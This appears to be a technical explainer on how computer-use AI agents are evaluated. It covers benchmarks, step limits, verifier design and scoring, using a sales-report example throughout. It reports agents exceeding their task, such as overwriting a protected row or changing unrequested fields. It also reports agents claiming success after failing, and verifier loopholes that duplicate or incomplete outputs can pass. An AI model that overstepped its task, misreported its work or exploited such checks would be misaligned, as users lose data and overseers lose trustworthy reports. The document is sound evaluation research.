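This prints the first file's header with the extra column name, then every later row with the name of its file. An application interface is a set of calls that lets other programs control an application. LibreOffice has one, which a script can use to open a sheet, change cells and save the file.

With a mouse and keyboard, the agent opens the January file, confirms an import dialog, and types the new heading and three file names. It then opens the February file, copies its two rows into the January sheet, types two more file names, and saves the sheet under a new name through several dialogs. Each additional sales file would add about a dozen actions but would not change the shell command.

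The shortest sequence of actions isn't always the safest. If the February file had its columns in a different order, the command would stack the amounts under the wrong heading without reporting an error, while an agent working in the spreadsheet would have both tables on screen. Graphical programs also fill in defaults that a command may leave to the agent. Zhou and colleagues found command-line agents that created the right objects but gave them the wrong names or identifiers because they had to guess these defaults.

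### Batches, stopping and step limits

An agent that sends several actions in one batch saves time but commits to the later ones before seeing the effects of the earlier ones. Typing three file names into three cells is safe to batch. Opening a file and then typing is riskier, because an unexpected dialog would receive the keystrokes.

In *OSWorld 2.0*, batching cut Claude Opus 4.8's average number of steps from 190.5 to 103 and raised the share of workflows it completed from 18.5% to 20.6%. Claude Opus 4.7's completion rate rose from 13.9% to 18.2%. With 108 workflows in total, Opus 4.8 completed about two more and Opus 4.7 about five more, so the gains could be partly due to chance.

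Step limits usually count the rounds in which the model observes and responds, so a batch of actions counts as one step. With batching, Opus 4.7 made an average of 597 tool calls in 161 steps, under a limit of 500 steps. The number of actions, H, can therefore exceed the step limit.

The step limit can also change which agent scores higher. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard lists results for limits of 150, 300 and 500 steps. At 150 steps, GPT-5.5, which always batches its actions, completed 13.0% of the workflows, and Opus 4.7 without batching completed 4.6%. At 500 steps, GPT-5.5 still completed 13.0%, but Opus 4.7 completed 13.9%.

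An attempt ends when the agent stops or reaches the limit. The agent may stop by taking a special action or by replying without a tool call. Stopping leaves the workspace unchanged but determines the state that the verifier will score. If an agent merges the sales rows in a spreadsheet window but stops before saving, it leaves no report on the disk. Wei and colleagues' harness therefore attempts a final save in applications where saving matters. The scored state can then include changes that the agent never saved, so the agent may get credit for work that its user would have lost.

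### How the action set changes what a score measures

*OSWorld* presents its tasks on a graphical desktop, but agents can do many of them partly or wholly through terminal commands and scripts, so a high score doesn't necessarily show skill with windows and menus. Epoch AI examined 361 of the tasks, with one reviewer classifying all of them and another checking a random sample. About 15% need only a terminal, such as one that asks the agent to force-quit a frozen program from the command line. In a further 30%, terminal commands and Python scripts can replace much of the intended clicking. One of these asks the agent to fill each blank cell in a range with the value above it. The agent must find out which spreadsheet is open, but a short script can do the rest.

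Nearly half the benchmark therefore requires little or no clicking, and a model could raise its score considerably just by getting better at scripting. The benchmark's official results now separate agents by whether they have coding actions. According to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of those results from August, Claude Fable 5 without coding actions completed 86.0% of the tasks, and the best agent of any type completed 90.2%.

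The 343-task comparison by Wei and colleagues, which covers 14 applications, also included a second graphical agent, GPT-5.4.

| Interface | Model | Success rate | Mean time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphical | GPT-5.4 | 75.2% | 288 s |
| Graphical | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.0% | 622 s |
| Command line | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.2% | 141 s |

Only the two Claude rows use the same model, but their agent software differs. In these rows, the graphical agent completed about 20 more tasks than the command-line agent but took 4.4 times as long. GPT-5.4 differs from the command-line agent in both model and interface, so comparing them can't show which caused the difference in results. Time also depends heavily on the model, as the two graphical rows show.

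Zhou and colleagues ran three models through both interfaces on 440 tasks, with the same starting states and verifiers. They rewrote the instructions to describe the desired result without mentioning clicks or commands.

| Model | Graphical | Command line |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% |

These gaps are much wider than the one that Wei and colleagues found, probably because the earlier command-line agent could write its own scripts, while these agents had to rely on ready-made commands that could satisfy only 37.6% of the conditions in the verifiers. When the researchers added the missing commands, the success rate of their best command-line agent rose from 48.2% to 69.3% with the same model, GPT-5.5. This was higher than the rate of any graphical agent. However, they used the verifiers to find out which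 commands were missing, so 69.3% is closer to an upper limit than to what a user could expect.

An agent can also have both interfaces. *CUA-Universe* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 244 *OSWorld* tasks, first with mouse and keyboard only and then with a command line as well. Five existing models gained between 0.8 and 3.3 percentage points, and GPT-5.5 went from 66.8% to 68.0%. The researchers also trained a small model on 4,923 successful attempts that could mix clicks and commands. It improved from 23.4% to 40.2% with the command line, while the same model without this training went from 21.7% to 24.6%. A little of the gain may have come from the prompt, which gave the location of the input file only when the command line was available.

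The untrained model apparently gained so little because it hardly used the new actions. On a separate set of 160 tasks designed for both interfaces, it never issued a command. The trained version used commands for a quarter of its actions, and GPT-5.5, which got the highest score, used only commands. *HybridCUA* (2026) likewise reports that training a model to combine the interfaces improved completion and efficiency. A larger action set makes more solutions possible, but a model may need training to find them.

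### Failed calls and uncertain results

In the sales run, the transition function, F, was simple because every call worked and nothing else changed the folder. In the simplest failure, the agent asks for a file that doesn't exist and gets an error, and the state stays the same.

Other failures do change the workspace. In the shell command above, `>` makes the shell create an empty `sales_report.csv` before `awk` starts. If no file name matched the pattern, `awk` would fail, leaving the empty report in place of any good one from earlier. A script that crashed between processing the two months could leave a report with only January's three rows.

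A call can also succeed but appear to fail. If a command appends February's rows but its confirmation never arrives, an agent that retries will append them again, leaving seven rows instead of five. The agent can avoid this by reading the report before retrying.

How easily an agent notices a failure depends partly on the interface. Yu and colleagues' shell returns a command's output, its error messages and a status showing whether the command succeeded. After a mouse click, the agent gets only another screenshot, which may look normal even if the click missed its target.

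When an agent uses both commands and a graphical interface, a command may edit a file that is already open in a window. The window may still show the old version, and saving from it could overwrite the edit. Shi and colleagues added small programs that refresh the window after such edits.

Some tools give different results for the same action in the same state. A script may draw a random sample, and a download may return a newer file. In these cases F gives a probability distribution over next states:

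s_t ~ F(s_(t−1), a_t)

Repeating the same actions can lead to a different score, so a single attempt is weak evidence of what an agent can do.

Live websites make this worse because they also change between evaluations. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of *OSWorld* tasks rely on live web data. In one task, the agent must find the cheapest hotel in New York for the following weekend. The verifier checks for certain elements at exact positions in the code of a TripAdvisor page, so no agent could pass if TripAdvisor redesigned the page.

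### Changes the agent did not cause

To cover changes by other people and programs, the transition function needs another input, w_t:

s_t = F(s_(t−1), a_t, w_t)

Suppose a colleague saves `sales_mar.csv`, which has five rows, after the agent lists the folder but before it runs its script. The report will have ten rows if the script selects every file with "sales" in its name, but five if it names only the January and February files. A verifier that computes the expected rows from the initial state s0 will reject the ten-row report, though many users would prefer it. The task writer has to decide which result is right and when the file should appear. If the file appears at a fixed time, a fast agent may finish before then and never face the change that the task is meant to test.

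*OSWorld 2.0*, a benchmark that the XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong released in June 2026, has 108 workflows. In ten of them, events such as new emails or chat messages change the task while the agent is working. The median workflow takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. The agents work with desktop applications and 31 websites that the lab hosts itself, so it can control what each site contains and when the content changes.

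In one of these workflows, which involves purchase orders, a chat message overrides an earlier rule while the agent is reading a request, and a later correction changes the budget and the permitted vendors. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the workbook in order but missed one of the approvals. GPT-5.5 edited the workbook's underlying code directly and overwrote a protected row. In such workflows, an agent has to keep checking its messages and revise earlier decisions when necessary.

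Six other workflows have a screen that keeps changing. In one, an advertisement drifts across a hotel booking page. The agent sees the close button in a screenshot and chooses the right coordinates, but the button has moved by the time the click arrives. The result of a click depends on how long the model took to choose it, but the basic equation s_t = F(s_(t−1), a_t) doesn't include that delay. People close such advertisements easily, which may help explain why 44% of the workflows that take a person less than half an hour were still hard for the agents.

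The best agent at release, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the workflows in full. Claude Opus 5 now has the highest result, 44.33%, on the leaderboard of Snorkel AI, a partner in the project. A second entry for the same model with the same listed settings shows 31.43%. The leaderboard includes no explanation for the difference, but Steel.dev, a site that tracks benchmark results, notes that a release in August changed both the tasks and the grading.

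Laboratories often report partial credit instead, which is the average share of a workflow's checkpoints that the agent satisfies. The newest partial-credit score is 89.3%, for Claude Fable 5.2, on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page. It comes from the offline part of a later version, OSWorld 2.1, so it isn't comparable with the 20.6%. The nearest figure from the original release is Opus 4.8's partial credit of 54.8%.

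Partial credit can be far higher than the completion rate because one missed checkpoint makes a workflow incomplete. In the run where Opus 5 completed 44.33% of the workflows, it scored 77.67% partial credit. Workflows have about 27 checkpoints each, so an agent that missed 22% of checkpoints at random would complete about one workflow in a thousand. Opus 5's misses must therefore be concentrated in some of the workflows.

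## How a verifier turns the requirement into checks

Because a program can't directly test whether an agent "merged all the sales files", a verifier checks conditions such as whether a file exists, how many rows it has, or whether two tables hold the same values. Whoever writes the verifier has to find conditions that are all true if and only if the agent has done what the user asked. The possible conditions depend on what the verifier can access.

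### What the verifier can look at

| Evidence | What it can settle in the sales task |
|---|---|
| Final state | what the report contains |
| Initial and final state | which rows the report should contain, and whether an input file changed |
| Both states and the reply | whether the agent told the user that it had left something out |
| Whole trajectory | whether the agent deleted `costs.csv` and then put it back |

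Many desktop benchmarks use only the final state. *DeskCraft* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) scores 538 tasks in programs such as the 3D editor Blender as 0 or 1 from the desktop's final state. Such a verifier can still contain facts about the starting state, because its author can write them in as constants. In the sales task, it could store the five expected rows. It could also recompute them from the sales files in the final state, but then an agent that deleted `sales_feb.csv` and reported only January's rows would pass, because the report would match the remaining file. Recomputing the rows from s0 avoids this problem.

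*ClawGym*'s checkers use the state both before and after the attempt. So does the harness in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026), an experiment on the damage that agents cause in databases. It computes every score from the difference between the two states of the database. The harness reads the data, access rights and settings directly, and never uses the agent's account of its work as evidence.

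Some requirements concern the agent's reply. For example, a user who asks how many lamps the shop sold in January wants a number. AppWorld, a simulated set of nine everyday apps, therefore tests the agent's answer as well as the apps' databases. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) extends it with tasks in which the agent has to get information from the user. Its evaluation also checks the conversation to see whether the agent asked for everything it was missing.

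*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a verifier that uses the agent's whole trajectory. Its benchmark, SABench, has 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The verifier extracts every successful write from the trajectory, replays the writes in order on the initial state s0, and checks whether the resulting state meets the goal. Separately, it compares the writes with a list of writes the user authorised. If the user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email and there are two such emails, the list is empty, so forwarding either one without asking is a violation.

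Bai and colleagues' formula omits the trajectory, but their published prompt for the rubric judge has an optional slot for a transcript of the run.

### Reading the state

A few lines of code can read a CSV file, but a spreadsheet's cells or a reference manager's library are harder to read because each application stores its data in its own way. For each application in *OpenComputer*, Wei and colleagues therefore generate a Python program that runs inside the sandbox and offers inspection commands called endpoints, with an average of 17.7 per application. Some endpoints return part of the application's state as structured text, and others test one condition.

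An endpoint uses whichever source is most reliable for its application. This may be the debugging interface for a browser, the UNO programming interface for LibreOffice, or a database query for a program that keeps its records in a database. Other endpoints parse saved files. In the sales-commission task, the checks can confirm that cell D2 contains an IF formula as well as the right rate, while a screenshot of the sheet would normally show only the rate.

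The endpoint's author has to know where the application keeps its data. One of Wei and colleagues' verifiers looked for photo tags in a file called `library.db`, but the installed version of darktable, a photo editor, defines its tags in `data.db`. The verifier treated the resulting query errors as missing tags and marked four conditions as failed, although the agent had met them. It is better to record verifier errors separately from agent failures. In the interface that Ning and colleagues use, a verifier returns Pass, Fail or Unknown, and the harness records a crash as an Error.

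The method of reading also determines whether unsaved work counts. UNO gives access to the document in memory, including unsaved edits, while a parser reads the copy on disk, so the same spreadsheet could pass one check and fail the other. Wei and colleagues' harness attempts a final save, which makes the two copies match if it succeeds. In the commission task, where saving the workbook is one of the conditions, this save can meet that condition even if the agent never saved.

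*ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is stricter. Its 2,910 short tasks test single controls on web pages, such as date pickers and sliders, and a verifier accepts only a committed state. In one task, the page has three similar tables, and the agent has to filter the invoices table to show late payments in euros. The right filters count only after the agent clicks that table's Apply button, and filtering the orders table doesn't count. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), the verifier reads the server's data, so an attempt fails if the page displays a forged "Saved" message but the change never reaches the server.

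A check should not change the state it reads. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a grader that reset the database, replayed the reference solution to find the right result, and then left that solution's changes in place. Scoring the same finished attempt twice would have exposed the fault, because the first scoring changed what the second one read. *Terminal-Universe* (2026), which builds command-line tasks, forbids tests from modifying the workspace and requires them to put temporary files in a separate folder.

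### Five checks for the sales report

A first attempt at a verifier for the sales task, with the original three files and no archive, might consist of five code checks:

1. The file `output/sales_report.csv` exists.
2. It has a column called `source_file`.
3. It has 5 rows.
4. It has at least one row, and each row occurs in the sales file that it names.
5. The three input files are unchanged.

Checks 1 to 4 can read the report in sH. Check 5 is a preservation check, so it has to compare sH with s0. If each check is worth one point, the score is the number of passes divided by five.

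Suppose an agent merges `costs.csv` along with the sales files. The report exists and has the new column, and the inputs are intact. But the report has 9 rows, and four of them name a file that isn't a sales file. This one mistake makes both check 3 and check 4 fail, so the score is 3/5 = 0.6.

An agent that does nothing scores 1/5 = 0.2 because it leaves the inputs unchanged. The verifier's author can avoid this by making check 5 a veto. The first four checks then determine the score, and failing the fifth reduces it to 0. The faulty merge now scores 2/4 = 0.5 and the untouched workspace 0/4 = 0. An agent that writes a perfect report and then deletes `costs.csv` also scores 0. With five separate points it would have scored 0.8, which seems too high when the cost records are lost.

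Check 4 includes the clause "at least one row" because a statement about every row is true of a table with no rows. Without the clause, a report with only a header line would pass the check.

A more serious gap is that an agent could copy the first January row five times and still pass all five checks, because the report would have five rows and each would occur in `sales_jan.csv`. None of the checks tests whether every required row is present.

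### Comparing complete sets of rows

The remedy is to build the full list of expected rows from the initial state and compare it with the report, counting repeats:

```
import csv
from collections import Counter
from pathlib import Path

def rows(path):
    with open(path, newline="") as f:
        return list(csv.DictReader(f))

expected = Counter(
    (r["date"], r["item"], float(r["amount"]), p.name)
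    for p in Path("before/project").glob("*sales*.csv")
    for r in rows(p))

found = Counter(
    (r["date"], r["item"], float(r["amount"]), r["source_file"])
    for r in rows("after/output/sales_report.csv"))

passed = (found == expected)
```

Here `before` and `after` are copies of s0 and sH, and a `Counter` records how often each row occurs. Repeats matter because a shop can sell two identical lamps on one day, which gives two identical lines in the file. If the verifier compared plain sets, it would accept a report that kept only one of those lines or listed every sale twice. *Terminal-Universe* also requires its test writers to recompute expected results from the input data, unless the instruction states the value.

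The comparison ignores row order because the instruction doesn't specify one. *Veritas* (2026), a system that generates verifiers, tells its models to use the weakest comparison that still separates correct from wrong results in such cases. Before writing a condition, the model has to check whether a correct result in a different but equivalent form would pass. The code above also follows this rule when it finds columns by name, so their order doesn't matter, and when it converts the amounts to numbers, so 40 and 40.00 count as equal. It is strict about the file name, however, and would reject `project/sales_jan.csv`.

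How loosely a verifier can compare values depends on where the data will be stored. CSV files have no types, so a check can safely treat "40" and 40 as the same. In a database, a number stored as text can cause errors in later sums and searches. *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of office work, describes a case in which the only error was the type of one stored field. Everything the user could see looked correct, and a check that ignored types would have missed the error.

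The full comparison can replace checks 3 and 4, which leaves three conditions: the file, the column and the rows. With the veto on changed inputs, the three versions of the verifier give these scores:

| Final state | Five points | Four points and a veto | Full comparison and a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct report | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| January's rows only | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| `costs.csv` merged as well | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
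| Header line only | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Five copies of one January row | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Correct report, `costs.csv` deleted | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing done | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The last version is the only one that gives full marks to the correct report and no other. But its partial scores are less informative, since a report with three of the five rows now gets the same credit as a bare header. The faulty merge's score also rises from 0.5 to 0.67 for the same work, because it now fails one condition out of three instead of two out of four. A partial score therefore depends on how the author divided the requirement into conditions, as well as on how much of it the agent met.

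### Rubrics and the combined score

Bai and colleagues score code checks in the first of these ways. If b_i is 1 when check i passes and 0 when it fails, the code score for m checks is their mean:

s_code = (b_1 + b_2 + … + b_m) / m

If the verifier also has a rubric, a language model, GPT-5.4 in the published evaluation, reads the instruction, the output files and other changed files, and gives each criterion j a score q_j of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The rubric score is a weighted mean:

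s_rubric = (w_1·q_1 + … + w_n·q_n) / (w_1 + … + w_n)

The weights are equal by default. If a note scores 1 for clarity and 0.5 for brevity, its rubric score is 0.75. If clarity had three times the weight, the score would be (3 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) / 4 = 0.875. A task with both kinds of checks gets the combined score

s_task = 0.7·s_code + 0.3·s_rubric

Bai and colleagues rely mostly on code checks because they regard concrete, reproducible changes in the workspace as the most reliable sign that a task is complete. Of the 200 tasks in their benchmark, 156 use code checks alone and 44 use both kinds of check.

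Suppose the sales task also asked for a covering note to the manager, and the agent that wrongly merged `costs.csv` wrote one that earned 1.0. With the five-point verifier, the total would be 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.72, which is 0.12 higher than the wrong report's own score of 0.6. The note may have made matters worse for the user if it confidently describes nine rows of sales. A criterion that the note must be faithful to the files would reduce this effect, provided the judge notices the error.

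Wei and colleagues left rubrics out of their main benchmark. They found 17 generated tasks with at least one condition that their code couldn't reliably check. For example, code can find the boxes and connectors in a drawing program but may not be able to tell whether an arrow visibly joins the right two boxes. They set these tasks aside for separate analysis, which keeps every official score reproducible but means the benchmark barely tests layout.

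### Partial credit or full success

Tasks in *OpenComputer* have 6.9 checks on average, and Wei and colleagues report two results for each agent. The mean reward is the average share of checks passed, and the success rate is the share of tasks on which the agent met every condition. GPT-5.4 had a mean reward of 88.4% but fully completed only 68.3% of the tasks. The last column shows the average reward on the tasks each agent failed to complete, calculated from these two figures by assuming that every completed task has a reward of 1.

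| Agent | Full success | Mean reward | Mean reward on uncompleted tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68.3% | 88.4% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.4% | 76.6% | 34% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 58.8% | 70.7% | 29% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% | 37.0% | 25% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 10.9% | 38.1% | 31% |

The choice of measure affects how models compare. GPT-5.4 leads Claude Sonnet 4.6 by about 4 points in full success but by about 12 in mean reward, because it got much further on the tasks it didn't finish. EvoCUA-8B, a small model trained for computer use, is slightly ahead of Gemini 3 Flash in mean reward but completed a third fewer tasks.

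For a user, full success usually matters more than partial credit. A sales report that lacks February isn't 80% as useful as a complete one, and a manager who relies on it may be worse off than with no report. Liu and colleagues' product formula reflects the same reasoning. Partial credit is better for training and for finding where agents go wrong. If a model almost never completes a task, a score of 0 on every attempt doesn't show which attempts came closer.

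Partial credit has two weaknesses that the sales example suggests. First, an agent may earn some points without doing any work. Wei and colleagues list nine checks for a task that asks the agent to arrange a piano piece for four instruments. Two of these, that the original file still exists and that the piece still has four measures in 4/4 time, pass before the agent has done anything. Second, one error can cause several checks to fail. In a *ClawGym* task, the agent had to plan reorders for items whose stock was at or below a set level. Qwen3-30B-A3B included several items above their set level, such as presentation folders with 12 in stock and a level of 10. The wrong rows carried over into the supplier totals and the order files, and the attempt scored 0.429.

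Bai and colleagues also used the scores to choose attempts to train on. They tried thresholds from 0.4 to 0.9 and got the best models by keeping attempts that scored above 0.5. They suggest that stricter thresholds discarded imperfect attempts that showed useful ways to recover from errors. At the 0.5 threshold, though, the attempt that merged `costs.csv` would have become a training example.

### Checking that nothing else changed

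Check 5 covers only three named files, so it would miss damage to anything else in the workspace, such as a contract in a neighbouring folder. In research on program specifications, the postcondition describes the requested result, and the frame condition requires everything else to stay the same. A verifier's author can write the postcondition from the instruction, but the instruction rarely specifies what belongs in the frame condition.

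A verifier that checks only the goal can miss damage to other data. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) compared the full state before and after agents' attempts at one task and found 20 cases of damage. In 18, the agent had left the field named in the goal untouched but altered others, such as a description or an implementation plan. The task's verifier counted all 18 as successes. SABench lists the authorised writes separately from the goal. On its unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of the attempts that reached the goal also made at least one write outside the list.

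AppWorld's tests include explicit checks for unintended changes. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) describes the tests for a task in which the agent sends payment requests to coworkers who haven't paid their share of a dinner. The tests check which database tables changed and that no existing request was edited or deleted. They then use the receiver of each new request to match it to an expected share.

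For the sales task, a similar design would list `output/sales_report.csv` as the only file that may change and fail any attempt that changed another. This covers the neighbouring contract without naming it. It would also fail an agent that left `merge.py` behind, so the author has to decide whether that is a fault. If it isn't, the list can allow new files in `project` while still forbidding changes to existing ones.

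A list of permitted tables doesn't restrict what happens inside them. Abrich repeated the last write of the reference solution in 48 AppWorld tasks. In the dinner task, this sent one coworker the same request twice, and the tests still passed because matching by receiver treats the two requests as one. The five-check verifier had a similar fault, accepting five copies of a row. The tests for six tasks, from two of the 16 templates, accepted a duplicate that had changed the data. In the other template, the repeated call added the same song to a queue twice. Abrich then added a condition to each of the two templates that requires the exact number of new records. The repaired tests rejected all six duplicates and still passed the six correct runs. AppWorld's guide for task authors recommends this kind of count, so the gap was in these two templates and not in the overall design.

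The most thorough preservation check compares the entire final state with an expected one. *OpenApps* (2025), a set of simulated apps, rewards the agent only if the complete state of the app equals the target. The Thinkingbox benchmark in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) compares the final database with a correct version prepared for each of its 507 business cases. This detects duplicate records and changes to unrelated objects without a separate rule for each. Abrich notes two problems with this approach. Some fields, such as timestamps, differ between correct attempts, and some tasks have several correct end states. In the sales task, the expected state would have to allow any row order, and with the archive folder present it might have to allow two different reports.

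A preservation check also needs evidence that survives until the verifier runs. WorkArena, a benchmark of browser tasks on the business platform ServiceNow, uses a script in each form page to set a flag if the agent changes a field outside the task. Submitting the form loads a new page, which normally clears the flag. When Abrich ran the verifier once after submission, it passed all 36 attempts that had filled in an unrequested field. In a further test of 12 fields, a copy of the verifier that kept the flag outside the page rejected every such attempt. Comparing the saved record with its default values might also work, and would be closer to comparing s0 with sH.

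Benchmarks differ in how a broken frame condition affects the score. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, each task has a list of required changes and a list of frame conditions, which are things that must not change. One task is to mark five unread invoice emails as read. An agent that marks only four gets partial credit but fails the task. If an agent marks all five and also an unrelated message, it has made every required change but broken a frame condition. The partial score is kept for analysis but does not count as success.

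### Testing the verifier before use

A verifier is a program and can have bugs, so its author should test it on states where the right verdict is known. For the sales task, a small test set might be:

| Test state | Required verdict |
|---|---|
| Untouched workspace | fail |
| Reference solution, s7 | pass |
| The same rows in another order | pass |
| Amounts written as 40.00 instead of 40 | pass |
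| `costs.csv` merged as well | fail |
| Five copies of one January row | fail |
| Correct report, `costs.csv` deleted | fail |

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FACET*, a system that generates command-line tasks, express the two most basic tests as a rule. A task is acceptable only if

B ∧ ¬V(s0) ∧ (sH ≠ ⊥) ∧ V(sH)

B means that the environment builds without errors, sH is the state after the reference solution runs from a clean start, and ⊥ means that the solution crashed. V is true when the verifier passes a state. The rule therefore requires the untouched workspace to fail and the reference solution to run and pass. If a task breaks the rule, the system repairs only the part at fault, and it discards the task if five rounds of repair don't fix it. *CUA-GYM* applies much the same tests in its five conditions.

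The verifier with five separate points passes these tests if only a score of 1 counts as a pass. It would still pass them with an added check that January's rows come first, because the reference solution happens to put them first. Finding an overly strict check like this one requires running the verifier on a valid alternative to the reference solution, and finding an overly lenient check requires running it on a faulty result.

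A verifier is more likely to be too strict when its author has seen the solution. In *FACET*, a language model writes the verifier after seeing both the initial state and the state that the reference solution produced. This helps the model write checks that match real file names and formats, but it could mistake an incidental detail of that solution for a requirement. Shi and colleagues therefore favour checks on states and behaviour over checks for exact commands. *Terminal-Universe* and *Veritas* withhold the solution, so the verifier's author has to derive the expected result from the task. This prevents it from copying incidental details, but it may misread the task and have no solution to reveal the mistake.

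*Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) adds a test for completeness. Its tasks consist of linked segments, each with a key step. The checks for a segment should fail both on the state before the segment and on the state left by a solution that lacks the key step. For the sales task, this would mean running the reference script without its line for the February file and confirming that the verifier rejects the result. For fairness, the paper also requires every path, port or account name that a check relies on to appear word for word in the instruction. The sales task meets this rule for `output/sales_report.csv` and `source_file`, but does not specify how to write the names inside the column.

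Testing against valid alternatives takes more work, because someone has to construct them. *MAC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that work in teams, took two tasks from each category and made six versions of the finished work for each task, 72 in all. Some were legal alternatives, such as a different allocation of housing with the handover records changed to match, or a sorting routine that gives the same order by another method. Others altered something protected, such as source notes. In the 36 versions of business tasks, the grader's verdict on every goal matched the one the researchers had specified in advance. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* instead planted known damage in every type of database and confirmed that its before-and-after comparison found it.

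*ClawGym* relies mostly on automatic filters because it has 13,500 generated tasks, each with its own verifier. After the trial run on the untouched workspace, GPT-5.4 reviews whether each checker tests the core requirements and whether it is too strict, for example by demanding exact wording that the user never asked for. It also reviews the rubric for criteria that repeat a code check, since these would count the same requirement twice.

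To select the 200 benchmark tasks, Bai and colleagues filtered the candidates further by having a strong and a weaker agent attempt each one four times. They kept a task only if the strong agent averaged at least 0.2, the weaker one averaged at most 0.6, and the strong one did better. People then reviewed the remaining tasks with GPT-5.4's comments and made the final decisions. Each task also had to have a full-score completion by either a strong agent or a person. This shows that full marks are possible, but not that the verifier accepts other valid solutions. The 0.2 minimum removes broken tasks, but it also removes tasks with a sound verifier on which every current agent scores close to zero.

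Human raters scored 50 training tasks, and verification quality averaged 3.92 out of 5, the second-lowest score after feasibility. These ratings are general impressions, so they don't measure how many of the 50 verifiers would pass a wrong result or fail a right one. The only way to find out is to run the verifiers on finished work already known to be right or wrong.

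## Why the final workspace is better evidence than the agent's reply

Few people would trust a score based only on the agent's claim that it finished the job. For the sales task, a harness could skip the comparison of rows and give full marks whenever the agent says the report is finished. This would take little extra work, because agents usually state in their replies whether the job is done, while a verifier takes a lot of work to build and can still be wrong. The reasons for distrusting such a score also help to show when a reply deserves some trust.

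### The argument and its conditions

The case for judging the workspace has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The instruction asks for a change in the workspace.
2. Success consists in that change.
3. The agent can write the same reply whether or not the change has happened.
4. So the reply is at most evidence of success, while the state of the workspace is what success consists in.

The first premise is false when the user only wants an answer, such as the number of lamps sold in January. It also needs a broad reading of "change". If a colleague has already saved a correct `sales_report.csv` in `output`, the agent should leave it alone, and sH will equal s0. Many requests also imply that certain files must stay as they are. More exactly, the instruction sets a condition on the final state, sometimes relative to the initial one. Bai and colleagues define a task as completed if the final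 state satisfies the user's instruction.

Meeting that condition is success only if the workspace includes the place where the user wants the result. Suppose `output` is a synchronised folder and the manager reads the copy on the company's server. If synchronisation fails, the local folder is correct but the manager has no report. The premise also assumes that the user cares about the result and not about how the agent produced it.

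The third premise depends on how the agent produces its reply. A language model writes the reply from its context, which contains the instruction, the model's earlier messages and the tool results. Usually nothing checks the reply against the files on disk. Suppose the agent's script runs inside `project`, saves to the relative path `output/sales_report.csv`, and creates any missing folders. The script prints "5 rows written", and the agent replies that a five-row report is in `output`. But the file is in `project/output`, and the `output` folder the user named is empty. The agent would probably have noticed the mistake if it had listed that folder before replying. An honest reply can therefore be wrong if the agent's observations are incomplete or wrong. The premise would fail if the harness wrote the closing message from the files it found, but that message would then be a check of the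 final workspace.

The third premise only makes a false reply possible. That is enough to show that a reply isn't proof, but its value as evidence depends on how often agents claim success after succeeding and after failing. By Bayes' rule,

odds of success after a claim = odds of success before it × L

L = P(claim | success) / P(claim | failure)

If an agent claims success after 90% of its successes and 30% of its failures, the likelihood ratio L is 3. On tasks it completes half the time, a claim of success raises the odds that it succeeded from 1:1 to 3:1, so three quarters of its claims are true. If it claims success every time, L is 1 and the claim adds no information.

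A verifier's verdict is also only evidence, because the verifier is a program that can misread the final workspace. A careful agent's reply could be more reliable than a check that looks only at a file's name. The state of the workspace determines whether the agent succeeded, so it is the right thing to judge, but a particular verifier deserves more trust than the reply only if it is wrong less often.

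### Four endings of the sales task

Either the report is in `output` or it isn't, and either the agent says it finished or it says it didn't.

| In `output` | The agent's reply | Name | Score from the state | What the user probably does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the correct five rows | the report is ready | true success | 1 | uses the report |
| the correct five rows | saving failed | underclaim | 1 | repeats finished work |
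| nothing | the report is ready | false success | 0 | tells the manager that the report is ready |
| nothing | saving failed | honest failure | 0 | fixes the problem or does the merge by hand |

An underclaim can occur when the script saves the file but the agent never receives the confirmation. A harness that relied on the reply would wrongly give this run 0 and the false success 1, but it would score the other two correctly.

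False success is usually the most harmful of the four. The user knows that work remains after an error message or an honest failure, but discovers a false success only when they or someone else opens the folder.

### How often agents claim success after failing

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured false success in two benchmarks. One, tau2-bench, simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. A program plays the customer, the agent uses tools to change bookings or orders, and an attempt succeeds if the final state matches the task's specification. From the benchmark's public leaderboard, Advani took 9,876 attempts by eight families of models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Of these attempts, 1,730 failed.

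Advani then searched the agent's last message in each failed attempt for phrases that claim completion, such as "successfully", "has been" and "all set", and for admissions and handovers, such as "I cannot", "I'm sorry" or an offer to transfer the customer to a person. A message with only claims of completion counted as a false success, and one with only admissions or handovers counted as an honest failure. Messages with both or neither counted as ambiguous.

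| Domain | Attempts | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecoms | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 21% |

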